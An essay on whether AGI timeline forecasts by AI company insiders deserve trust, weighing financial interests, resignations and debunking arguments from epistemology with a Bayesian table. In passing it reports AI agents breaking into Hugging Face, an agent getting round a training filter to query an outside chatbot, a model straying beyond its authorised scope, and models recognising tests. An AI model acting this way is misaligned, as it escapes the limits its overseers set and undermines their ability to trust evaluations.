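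Suppose, generously, that forecasts caused the whole increase from $410 billion to $725 billion and that all of it went towards AGI. Suppose also that AGI requires a training run of a fixed size, and that the price of computing halves every two and a half years. A company that doubles its budget can afford the run two and a half years earlier than if it waited for prices to fall. A budget 77% larger brings the date forward by about two years, and even a tenfold increase brings it forward by only a little over eight years. The gain is smaller if heavy demand pushes up the price of chips and electricity.

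Two years is a lot to somebody who expects AGI in 2030. But the calculation assumes that the obstacle to AGI is a lack of computing power. If present methods lack something that more computing can't supply, the extra data centres won't bring AGI nearer, although some of the money may pay for research into other methods. Japan's government launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would reason and understand ordinary language. It spent about $400 million over ten years, and the United States and Britain started large programmes in response, but none of the programmes produced such a machine.

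This makes it awkward to call AGI both impossible and a self-fulfilling promise. Belsunces Gonçalves calls it "not technically feasible", but also says that stories about AGI help create technologies that do not yet exist. A critic who believes the second claim has a reason to expect AGI earlier than if nobody had hyped it. Anyone estimating a date should take the $725 billion into account, whatever led the companies to spend it.

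### When a forecast works against itself

Hype about a technology can also delay it. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for customers they did not yet have, and many went bankrupt after 2000. If AI companies borrow against profits they expect from AGI by 2030 and AGI does not arrive by then, their lenders may refuse to fund the next attempt. AGI could then arrive later than it would have with slower, steadier spending. The fibre-optic cable remained useful for decades, but AI chips go out of date within several years, so a crash in AI would leave less behind, mainly buildings and power connections.

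A warning can delay AGI more directly, by persuading people to slow down. Suppose a water company warns that a reservoir will be empty by August, and the town responds by banning hosepipes. The water then lasts until the autumn rain, and the forecast fails only because people believed it.

Warnings about AI have had little success of this kind so far. No leading developer stopped training after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI the same year. Fear of dangerous AI had already helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, which together have probably brought AGI closer.

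If governments acted on a warning, its accuracy would become hard to judge. Suppose governments limit the size of training runs next spring, and the highly dangerous systems that Jacob Coxon expects by the end of 2027 do not appear. His critics would say he was wrong, and he would say the limit had prevented the systems from being built. To settle the disagreement, they would need to work out what the companies could have built without the limit.

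## Whether those who warn believe what they say

Jacob Coxon had a smaller financial stake in his forecast than most people who make similar ones. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon said.

Richard Seymour called the warnings a sales pitch but accepted that Coxon believed his own. David Sacks, by contrast, sees them as a deliberate strategy of fear-mongering. The difference matters for predicting when AGI will arrive, because a forecast that a company makes up to sell shares is no evidence about AI, while an insider's honest forecast may reflect things that outsiders have not seen yet.

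### A fear older than the companies

In 1951, when nobody was selling AI, Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Turing, who had worked out much of the theory behind the modern computer, added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, published the argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful at first, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In 1998, by then retired, he wrote that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for this danger at book length in *Superintelligence*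 in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed.

Some founders of AI companies also gave these warnings early, and Émile Torres quotes several in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Torres quotes them to show that they helped start the race they fear, but the quotations also show that they gave these warnings before there were fortunes to protect.

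So the companies did not invent the fear to sell shares, but predictions that AGI is near are more recent than the fear itself. Turing did not say when machines would take control, and Bostrom reported surveys in which the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2040. Legg's forecast of 2028 is an exception. Most confident talk of AGI within a few years began after 2020, when a lot of money already depended on it.

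Some of the people who now expect human-level AI soon have no AI product to sell. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, used to think that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. In 2023 he told the US Senate that it was probably five to twenty years away.

### What the resignations cost

Economists call an act a *costly signal* when people who don't hold a belief would lose more by it than people who do. Resigning from an AI company over the danger is a good example. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030 does not expect to enjoy his shares for long, so giving them up costs him less than it would cost a colleague who was only pretending to believe this.

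Hinton gave up the least money. He was 75 when he left Google in May 2023, and Google had bought his small company for $44 million ten years earlier. He said he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He did risk his standing, since his reputation rests on the neural networks he was now warning about. He told *The New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work.

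Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. He resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, most of what he and his family owned. OpenAI dropped the threat in May, after journalists reported it, and he kept the shares, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused. He has since co-founded the AI Futures Project, where his reputation depends partly on short timelines, but he took the risk before he had that reputation.

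Coxon's financial sacrifice is harder to measure. He never owned the Anthropic shares, and Mills reports that he still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. If the advertising argument is right and warnings of doom push up the value of AI companies, he gains a little from his own warning. But he also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would be terrible for its shares. Anthony Ha of TechCrunch thought Coxon differed from the executives who talk about risk because he had given up his job over his opinion, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026).

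He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that he was worried about what competition would make it do later. So he resigned and gave up his shares because of a forecast, which is good evidence that he believes it.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers at the companies choose their words to sound sensible in the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately" (quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Salespeople usually do the reverse, and sound more excited in front of customers than among themselves. This is one man's account of private conversations, but he had worked at both companies and was criticising both.

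Evan Hubinger, who backed him up the next day, kept his job at Anthropic. His reply is still more convincing than an ordinary warning because it made admissions that few marketing departments would approve. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Anthropic attracts business customers partly through its reputation for safety, and it published its prospectus seven weeks after his reply.

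### Pauses, pledges and contracts

Torres asks in Salon why people who fear AGI keep funding and founding the companies that try to build it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who calls AI the biggest risk of this century, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. According to Torres, such people think somebody will eventually build AGI, so it had better be them. Coxon gave the same account of his colleagues at Anthropic.

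A person can sincerely reason like this. But the reasoning would also excuse almost anything a company wanted to do, so continuing to build is poor evidence either way. Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence, and OpenAI made several in 2026:

- In August it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.
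- In September an agent got round a filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.
- It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) likewise puts the decision down to a poor showing in safety evaluations.

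These decisions gave competitors time to catch up or pull ahead, and they are hard to explain as publicity. Sean O'Kane of TechCrunch said that the recent incidents did not look like carefully packaged promotion, and suggested that companies had not fully mastered how their models behave. But a company that thought superintelligence was a fantasy would also withdraw a product that might hack strangers, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses show that OpenAI takes the misbehaviour of present models seriously, but they are weaker evidence of what it expects in 2028.

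Anthropic also gave up business when, in February 2026, it refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a risk to national security, as Nolan recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This shows that the company will lose customers over a principle, though again the dispute was about how existing models are used.

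That same month Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Still, a company that cared only about appearances could have kept the pledge until it had to break it.

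Other conduct fits badly with the warnings. Within two weeks in June, OpenAI and Anthropic warned that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models and filed to sell shares, as Stan noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (2026). Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. All this is compatible with believing that the danger is real and that a rival would handle it worse, but it is hard to reconcile with believing that Anthropic's next model will probably kill everyone.

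Contracts give better evidence about timing. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and that it cannot cancel most of these deals. The $450 billion is about thirteen times its revenue over the previous twelve months. It owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage". Managers who privately expected progress to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But Anthropic's managers could have signed them expecting only very large sales of improved chatbots and coding tools, and if they are wrong, shareholders and lenders will bear much of the loss.

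Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million shares in its IPO, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) announced, those shares were worth almost $2 billion. The sale is weak evidence about their beliefs, because most people with that much wealth in one company would sell some of it.

### Extinction in a prospectus

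Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and became the first leading AI developer to sell shares to the public in its own right, as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) noted. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI has filed only confidentially.

The website The State of AI argued in September that for five years existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a filing about it. American law lets buyers of shares sue the company, its directors and the underwriting banks if the prospectus misstates or omits an important fact.

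Anthropic's warning of existential risk is conditional. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it applies to advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic added that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

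Thezvi complained that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only in the passive voice. The statement that "concerns have been raised" can be true even if no director shares them. Hubinger and Amodei have both spoken for themselves and given percentages, while the passage in the prospectus has no figure or date. Amodei also warned in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the whole internet.

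Amodei does speak more boldly when nobody can sue him, as a critic could point out, but this doesn't show that he is insincere, because lawyers would tone down a sincere essay as readily as an insincere one. They would also have listed risks that the directors consider remote, since disclosure protects the company.

So the filing is weak evidence that Anthropic's directors think extinction is likely. It is better evidence that some of the staff are worried, because it states this as a fact about the company, and the statement would be false if they were only pretending. Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, and that a test can show less when a model recognises it as a test. These are awkward admissions for a company that sells itself on safety.

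Anthropic said in the filing that near-future models could substantially automate AI development. Of the statements journalists have picked out, this comes closest to a forecast of fast progress. But because of the word "could", an investor would have trouble suing if the automation never came.

### Who gains from playing the danger down

*Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay by Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, makes its own genealogical critique. It borrows the economists' story of the Baptists, who wanted alcohol banned out of conviction, and the bootleggers, who wanted it banned because that was good for business. In AI, Andreessen wrote, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". Rules based on that idea would be expensive for the start-ups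 he owns shares in, so a reader who distrusts Amodei because of Anthropic's finances has the same kind of reason to distrust Andreessen.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have similar interests, since governments that feared extinction might limit chip sales or ban the publication of powerful models. But neither man has argued that AGI is far away. In March 2024 Huang said that AI would probably do well on every human test within five years, so AGI would arrive soon if it meant passing such tests. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". AI that is powerful, close and safe suits them both. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers expect AGI soon, and Meta can more easily justify its spending on data centres to shareholders.

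Fewer people profit from saying that AGI is a long way off. One is LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on an alternative to large language models. Investors have more reason to fund it if language models are a dead end, but LeCun had been calling them one for years before he founded the company. Critics who sell books and newsletters have a similar but much smaller stake.

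There are therefore large financial interests on both sides of the debate over whether AGI is dangerous, but in the debate over when it will arrive, most of the money depends on its being near. People who disagree about whether AGI will kill us often share that interest.

### How sincere people can be wrong about the date

Suppose 1,000 researchers are good enough to work at a leading AI company, and 100 of them expect AGI within five years. Half of those 100 join, because they think this is the most important work in the world. Of the other 900, only one in twenty joins. Nobody has changed their mind, but the company now has 50 researchers who expect AGI within five years and 45 who do not. If they all answer honestly, a journalist who interviews them will correctly report that most insiders think AGI is close, although nine in ten of the original 1,000 disagree.

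In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published a detailed year-by-year forecast of AI progress up to 2026. He already expected rapid progress, so he did not get that view from working at OpenAI. People who hold it have more reason than others to apply there.

Once people join an AI company, their colleagues can make them surer of what they believe. Coxon told WIRED that he heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" at Anthropic, and that the consensus there was that the next year or two would be crunch time for humanity. In 1969 the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French students discuss Charles de Gaulle and Americans in small groups. The students' mild liking for de Gaulle and mild dislike of Americans both grew stronger after the discussions. In like-minded groups, the new arguments people hear mostly support what they already think. Coxon seems to have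 noticed something similar at Anthropic, where he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helped to justify pushing ahead.

Money can also change what people honestly believe. In a 1993 experiment, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave students the same documents from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and assigned each student to one side. Before negotiating, the students privately guessed how much a judge had awarded and earned a bonus for a close guess. Those on the motorcyclist's side still guessed about $14,500 more on average than those on the driver's. In a later experiment, the gap was much smaller among students who learned their side only after reading the documents.

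An Anthropic employee with shares is in a similar position, because her shares are worth most if very capable AI arrives soon and the company keeps control of it. A bias like the students' would make her expect AGI too early and worry about extinction too little. That bias therefore can't easily explain why she thinks AI may kill everyone, but it might explain why she thinks AGI is three years away rather than fifteen. Thezvi notes that some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which makes greed a less likely motive. The pledges don't remove the bias, because someone who plans to give the money away still wants more of it.

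Giving up the shares does not undo these influences either. Coxon formed his views over three years when he was paid by OpenAI and Anthropic, and when most of his colleagues worked on the same problem. Bengio's case is a better check, because he changed his mind while at a university.

Insiders' one real advantage is that they see models before anyone else does. Coxon said that models detecting when someone is testing them was "just a daily fact" of his work. OpenAI's staff have used GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public may never see. This early access is a good reason to listen to insiders about what AI can do now. But their forecasts for 2028 or 2030 also depend on how fast progress will continue, and seeing models a few months early helps much less in predicting that.

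Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. He had no shares in an AI company and no colleagues who talked about crunch time.

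## When the origin of a belief counts against it

I. J. Good's forecast failed, although nothing about its origin looks suspicious. Critics of AI timelines, by contrast, find something suspicious in a forecast's origin, such as a shareholding, and conclude that the forecast is doubtful. Logic textbooks call this kind of reasoning the *genetic fallacy* ("genetic" as in genesis).

The usual example is the chemist August Kekulé, whose idea that the benzene molecule is a ring came from a dream of a snake eating its own tail. He later confirmed the idea by experiment. McBrayer (2018) says in *The Epistemology of Genealogies* that it would be silly to attack Kekulé's results because the idea came to him in his sleep.

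In the 1930s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the *context of discovery*, how someone comes upon an idea, from the *context of justification*, how she supports it. According to Amia Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, he seems to have had a political reason. The Nazis were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he drew the distinction in a book he wrote in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Ward (2010) reports in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that logic books traditionally define the genetic fallacy as confusing these two contexts.

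People can also commit the fallacy in a belief's favor. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because, according to a study, she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her donations, we might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right. Likewise, Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares because of his forecast, but the forecast could still be wrong.

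McBrayer denies that there is a genetic fallacy. Suppose you draw a marble from an urn without looking, then learn that 90% of the urn's marbles are white. You have a good reason to think yours is white, and that reason comes entirely from the marble's origin. Likewise, learning that a belief came from a source that is right 90% of the time gives you a good reason to think the belief is true. Queloz, in *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, defines the mistake more narrowly, as relying on facts about an origin that are *irrelevant* to the conclusion. So accusing a critic of Anthropic of the genetic fallacy doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides still have to work out whether a forecaster's pay is relevant to her forecast.

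### The book about Namibia

Korman and Locke (2021), in *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, describe a reader called Nysha who learns from a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia. She then finds out that the author has never visited the country, read about it or spoken to anyone who has been there. He made everything up to publish a book.

Nysha should stop believing that Namibia has monarchs, at least until she finds a better source. She has an *undercutting defeater*, which is information that removes her reason for a belief without giving her reason to think it false. If she had instead read that entomologists had searched Namibia for years without finding any monarchs, she would have a *rebutting defeater*, which is information that gives reason to think a belief false. The entomologists' report would count against her belief even if the book's author had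 lived in Namibia all his life.

Learning how a belief arose can both remove the reason for holding it and give a reason to think it false. McBrayer imagines a driver who thinks his tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend finds that the wire to the gauge is cut, the driver has no idea how much petrol he has. If the friend finds that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, the driver loses his reason for thinking the tank is full and gains a reason for thinking it is empty. Critics who say that AI companies talk up their technology for money are usually giving a reason to disregard the companies' claims, as with the cut wire, though they sometimes write as if they had found a reason to think the claims false.

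An undercutting defeater only affects the grounds it is about. Philosophers use the example of a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers that he once took the pill, and who knows nothing else about the battle, should suspend judgment until he has looked it up. A historian who took the same pill but has studied the campaign can keep her belief, because she has plenty of other evidence. Similarly, if a researcher first heard about AGI on an Extropian mailing list in 1996 but now relies on thirty years of results, the mailing list matters little.

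A forecast can be reasonable even if we can completely explain why someone believes it without assuming that it is true. In Korman and Locke's example, Sonny reasonably believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise hasn't caused his belief because it hasn't happened yet. Likewise, the events of 2030 play no part in explaining why people at OpenAI expect AGI by 2030 or why a critic doubts it, so pointing this out doesn't count against their belief.

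Korman and Locke propose a different test. Roughly, a belief fails when the believer can no longer reasonably think that the facts she treats as her reasons support it, given everything else she ought to accept. Sonny's reasons are past sunrises, and they pass the test. Nysha's reason is what the book says, and it fails once she knows how the author worked. Whether an AI forecast passes depends on what the forecaster relies on. If she relies on measured improvements in language models, whether they support her date doesn't depend on who pays her. But if she relies on what everybody says at lunch, it matters a great deal who those people are.

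The commercial critique most resembles another of their cases. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim in number theory, because he thinks a mathematician told him that somebody had proved it. In fact he heard this from the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who tell everyone the theorem has been proved so that they can profit from its reputation. They have no idea whether a proof exists. Fred should give up his belief, even though the theorem is true and Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. People who spread a claim for money, without caring whether it is true, may still be spreading a true one. But the comparison is unfair to AI companies in one respect, because their staff know a lot about AI.

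### "You just believe that because"

In 2010 the philosopher Roger White published a paper on the retort "You just believe that because…". The retort is hard to assess because "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason. Suppose someone says that an engineer expects AGI soon "because she works at OpenAI". This may mean that her shares and her colleagues have biased her, or equally that she has gained expertise by seeing at work what the newest models can do. For many engineers, both are probably true.

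Egeland (2022) reports in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* that White distinguished two ways the cause of a belief might discredit it. The cause may be so bad that the belief never had any justification, as with wishful thinking. Or the believer may have had a good reason and then learned something that defeats it, as Nysha did. White doubted that any general principle leads from the causes of our beliefs to the conclusion that we don't know what we think we know.

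One principle he rejected is that you are unjustified in believing something if you would have believed it even if it were false. In his example, a jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and a DNA match, and reasonably believes that nobody framed the defendant. The jurors would believe the same thing if conspirators had planted all of that evidence, but such a conspiracy is far-fetched. The critics' suspicion about AI companies is more damaging because it concerns an ordinary case, in which AGI is decades away, nobody has faked anything, and the companies still say AGI is near.

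Klement identifies a kind of argument that is entirely fair to challenge by pointing to a belief's origins. It infers that a belief is true from the fact that someone holds it, because the belief's truth is part of the best explanation of why they hold it. In 2002, for example, Klement was sure that the next summer Olympics would be in Athens but couldn't remember how he knew. He reasoned that he had most likely read it in a newspaper, since he doesn't form such beliefs at random, and so it was probably true.

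People often argue that thousands of engineers at the leading AI companies expect AGI soon, and that the best explanation is that they can see it coming. A critic may reply that a better explanation is that the companies attract people who already expected AGI, and those people then spend their days talking to one another. Klement says that a reply like this commits no fallacy, although it looks very much like one. The reply removes one argument for thinking that AGI is near, but it does not show that AGI is far away, and it does not affect arguments like Leonard Dung's, which rely on the effects of scale rather than on what engineers think.

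### Srinivasan's doubts

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. Most people feel that this counts against the Greeks' belief in gods with human bodies. Srinivasan asks why it should, since the gods might really look like us. She thinks the critic's best answer is that the Greeks formed their belief in an *unsafe* way, one that could easily have led them to a false belief. She then raises two problems for this answer.

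First, the critic has to say which way of forming beliefs he means. Somebody might tell Srinivasan that she holds feminist views because of a left-wing education, and would hold others if she had gone to a different school. She would answer that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught, and that she has reflected on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. She argues that nobody can say which description is right without already taking a view on whether her beliefs are well founded, which was the question. An Anthropic researcher who is told that she believes whatever suits her employer can similarly reply that she bases her beliefs on what she sees the models do.

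McBrayer finds the same difficulty in a theory that traces religion to a mental habit of attributing every rustle in the bushes to an agent. The habit is reliable if we count the times it detects other people, but unreliable if we count goblins and trolls. A forecaster's methods might likewise look good if we count her predictions of next year's test scores, but bad if we group her with everyone who has predicted human-level AI since 1956.

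The second problem is that the argument defeats itself. It relies on the premise that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers who trained at Oxford in recent years are especially likely to accept this premise, so if an accident of education discredits a belief, it discredits the premise too. *Genealogy of Belief* (Srinivasan 2015), a seminar handout, goes through five versions of the debunking argument and ends with the same warning.

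Both problems are less serious for a critique of AI timelines than for the attacks on morality and religion that Srinivasan mainly has in mind. Forecasts, unlike moral beliefs, can eventually be checked against events, so anyone can compare a company's old predictions with what happened without first deciding whether its latest one is right. A critic who says that people with shares in AI companies make unreliable forecasts is also making a claim about one group, not about every belief with an accidental history, so the accidents of her own education don't refute it.

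Srinivasan still finds some force in these critiques. Anyone who keeps her beliefs after learning how much chance went into them has to regard herself as lucky. William Paley, who died four years before Darwin was born, thought that living things showed the work of a designer. We know better partly because we were born later. In the dispute over timelines, the insider thinks she is lucky to work where people build the models, while the critic thinks he is lucky to be outside, where nobody talks about crunch time. Each may have arguments, but feeling lucky doesn't support either view.

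Srinivasan also describes a kind of critique that examines whose power a belief supports and what it makes hard to imagine, rather than whether it is true. She finds this kind of critique in Friedrich Nietzsche and in the feminist legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon. She calls its constructive side *worldmaking*, which means changing the world by changing how people describe it. In one of her examples, saying "sex worker" instead of "prostitute" makes it natural to ask about labour rights.

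Some criticism of AGI makes more sense as worldmaking than as forecasting. Emily Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines", a name that makes it sound absurd to ask when they will take over the world. When Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a handful of people with particular dreams, they remind readers that people chose this goal and could choose another. That may be worth doing, but it gives no reason to expect AGI later unless it persuades people to stop funding the work. Srinivasan observes that the best worldmakers often talk as though they were simply reporting what they see. This makes it hard for readers to tell a campaign from a prediction, whether the speaker is a critic or a chief executive announcing the Intelligence Age.

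Queloz, too, writes about what ideas are for. He is interested in practices, such as using a concept, which can be useful or harmful but not true or false. An account of a practice's origin may show what need it arose to meet. If we still have that need, that is a reason to keep the practice. If the account gives us reasons against the practice, we should consider dropping it. Often the account gives us no reason either way. Suppose AI companies began publishing timelines purely to raise money. That might be a good reason for newspapers to stop printing them, but one of the predicted dates could still be correct.

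But the original conditions may have disappeared, a problem that Queloz takes from another philosopher, Nicholas Smyth. According to one theory, morality arose because people in bands of 50 to 150 were bound to meet each other again, which isn't true of people in a modern city. The conditions in which people make AGI forecasts have changed too. In the 1990s, Extropians swapped predictions on a mailing list for their own interest. Anthropic now has to decide how much computing to rent for the next ten years, so forecasts probably serve a different purpose for it than they did for the Extropians.

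Queloz also notes that some practices claim authority from their origin. Catholic bishops, for instance, trace their authority back to the Apostles, so a historian who found a break in the line would raise a serious objection. Similarly, a forecaster who tells people to trust her date because she worked it out by careful reasoning loses that authority if it turns out that she got the date from her friends.

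### The critique in numbered steps

Egeland offers a general form for debunking arguments. Someone holds a belief for a certain reason; the reason is no good, or something defeats it, or the belief doesn't properly rest on it; so the belief is unjustified. This form yields a conclusion about the *believer*, and says nothing about whether the belief is true. The critics of AI timelines seldom set their argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction would be:

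1. Most of the prominent people who say that AGI is near work for AI companies, own shares in them or belong to communities that have long expected it.
2. These ties would lead them to say that AGI is near whether or not it is.
3. If people would say something whether or not it is true, their saying it is no evidence that it is true.
4. So the fact that these people say AGI is near is no evidence that it is.

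The third premise is sound, since such people are like the gauge with the cut wire. The first is roughly right, with well-known exceptions such as Yoshua Bengio. The argument depends mostly on the second, which is much stronger than the evidence for it. Shares, hiring and lunchtime conversation probably make people more likely to say that AGI is near, but it would take much more evidence to show that they would say so whatever they saw.

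Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that the forecast is false, though readers may take the conclusion that way. It would follow only if the forecasters were wrong more often than chance, like the reversed gauge. Klement calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare, since even a magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. His examples of anti-reliable sources are teenagers determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe, and astrologers who make very detailed predictions.

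AI forecasters might be another exception, since many of them, including Herbert Simon and I. J. Good, gave dates that were too early. Someone who says every minute that the bus will come in the next minute is wrong every time until it comes. Similarly, a string of failed forecasts is a reason to give the next one less weight, but a poor reason to think that the AI they predicted will never arrive.

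A milder reading is that the forecasters' testimony is worthless, which follows if the second premise is literally true. If the premise is only partly true, their testimony is worth less than it seems, and we need a way to say how much less.

Critics may also say that people who expect AGI soon have no justification for it, but that depends on the person. A man who expects AGI by 2030 only because he heard Sam Altman say so is in Nysha's position. Dung is not, because he has given an argument. Klement points out that an argument's soundness depends on its logic and premises, whoever puts it forward. Lacking justification is also different from being wrong. Egeland mentions the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who had good evidence for his false belief that heat is a fluid called caloric. Conversely, the man who trusts Altman could be right without being justified.

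The remaining possibility is that readers should become less confident that AGI is near. Whether they should, and by how much, depends on what they believed before and why.

### How far to move

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, then hears someone say it will happen. How much she should change her mind depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the person is to say this if it is true than if it is false. If an expert with nothing at stake would predict AGI in 80% of the cases in which it is coming and in 20% of the cases in which it isn't, the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4.

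In 20 of 100 possible futures, AGI arrives within ten years, and the expert says yes in 16 of those. She also says yes in 16 of the 80 futures where it doesn't arrive. AGI therefore arrives in half of the 32 futures where she says yes, so her answer should move the reader from 20% to 50%. A quicker way to get the same result is to turn 20% into odds of 1 to 4 and multiply by the ratio of 4, which gives 4 to 4, or even odds.

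The table compares the neutral expert with three less helpful sources. All the figures are invented.

| What the reader hears | Chance of hearing it if AGI is coming | Chance of hearing it if not | Likelihood ratio | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" from a neutral expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| "Yes" from a partly biased source | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| "Yes" from a source that would say so regardless | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
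| A bare "yes" from a source that would have shown good evidence if it had any | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 11% |

The critique's second premise puts AI companies in the third row, where the reader's confidence ends up where it started. McBrayer makes the same point more generally, arguing that learning that a source has no connection with the truth gives you no information about the claim, so it shouldn't change your confidence in either direction. If the companies belong in the second row, which seems more likely, their forecasts should still raise the reader's confidence, but by 7 points instead of 30.

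To push her below 20%, a critic needs the fourth row. Suppose that a company would publish any convincing evidence it had, and that it would have such evidence in 60% of the futures in which AGI is coming but in only 20% of those in which it isn't. It would have only its word to offer in the remaining 40% and 80% respectively. A bare assertion is then twice as likely if AGI isn't coming, so the reader should lower her estimate to 11%. Similarly, a house buyer may suspect a bad roof when an agent praises the neighbourhood at length but never mentions the roof.

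This is a respectable argument, but it assumes the company is willing to show what it has. A company that hides its best results from competitors, or thinks them too dangerous to publish, would be silent whether or not AGI were near. Its silence is then weak evidence, and the ratio moves back towards 1. So the critic has to say what evidence the company would have published if AGI were near, and why it wouldn't have kept that evidence secret.

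The ratios also explain why two people can hear the same exposé and rightly respond differently. One reader mistakes a company's forecast for a neutral expert's and goes from 20% to 50%. She then learns about the shares. She should remove the ratio of 4, which returns her to 20%, and apply 1.5 instead, which brings her to 27%. Her confidence falls a lot, although she has learned nothing about AI. Another reader never gave the company's forecast any weight and is at 20% for other reasons. The exposé should not lower his confidence. If he divides his odds by 4 to correct for the bias, he ends up at 6%, which is too low because the forecast never raised his odds.

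Someone who has read about AI for years usually can't say how much of her 50% came from Altman, from Hinton or from a chatbot that once impressed her, so she has to estimate. But she should at least ask herself whether she has already discounted what tech executives say, because cynicism about them is common and many readers did so long ago.

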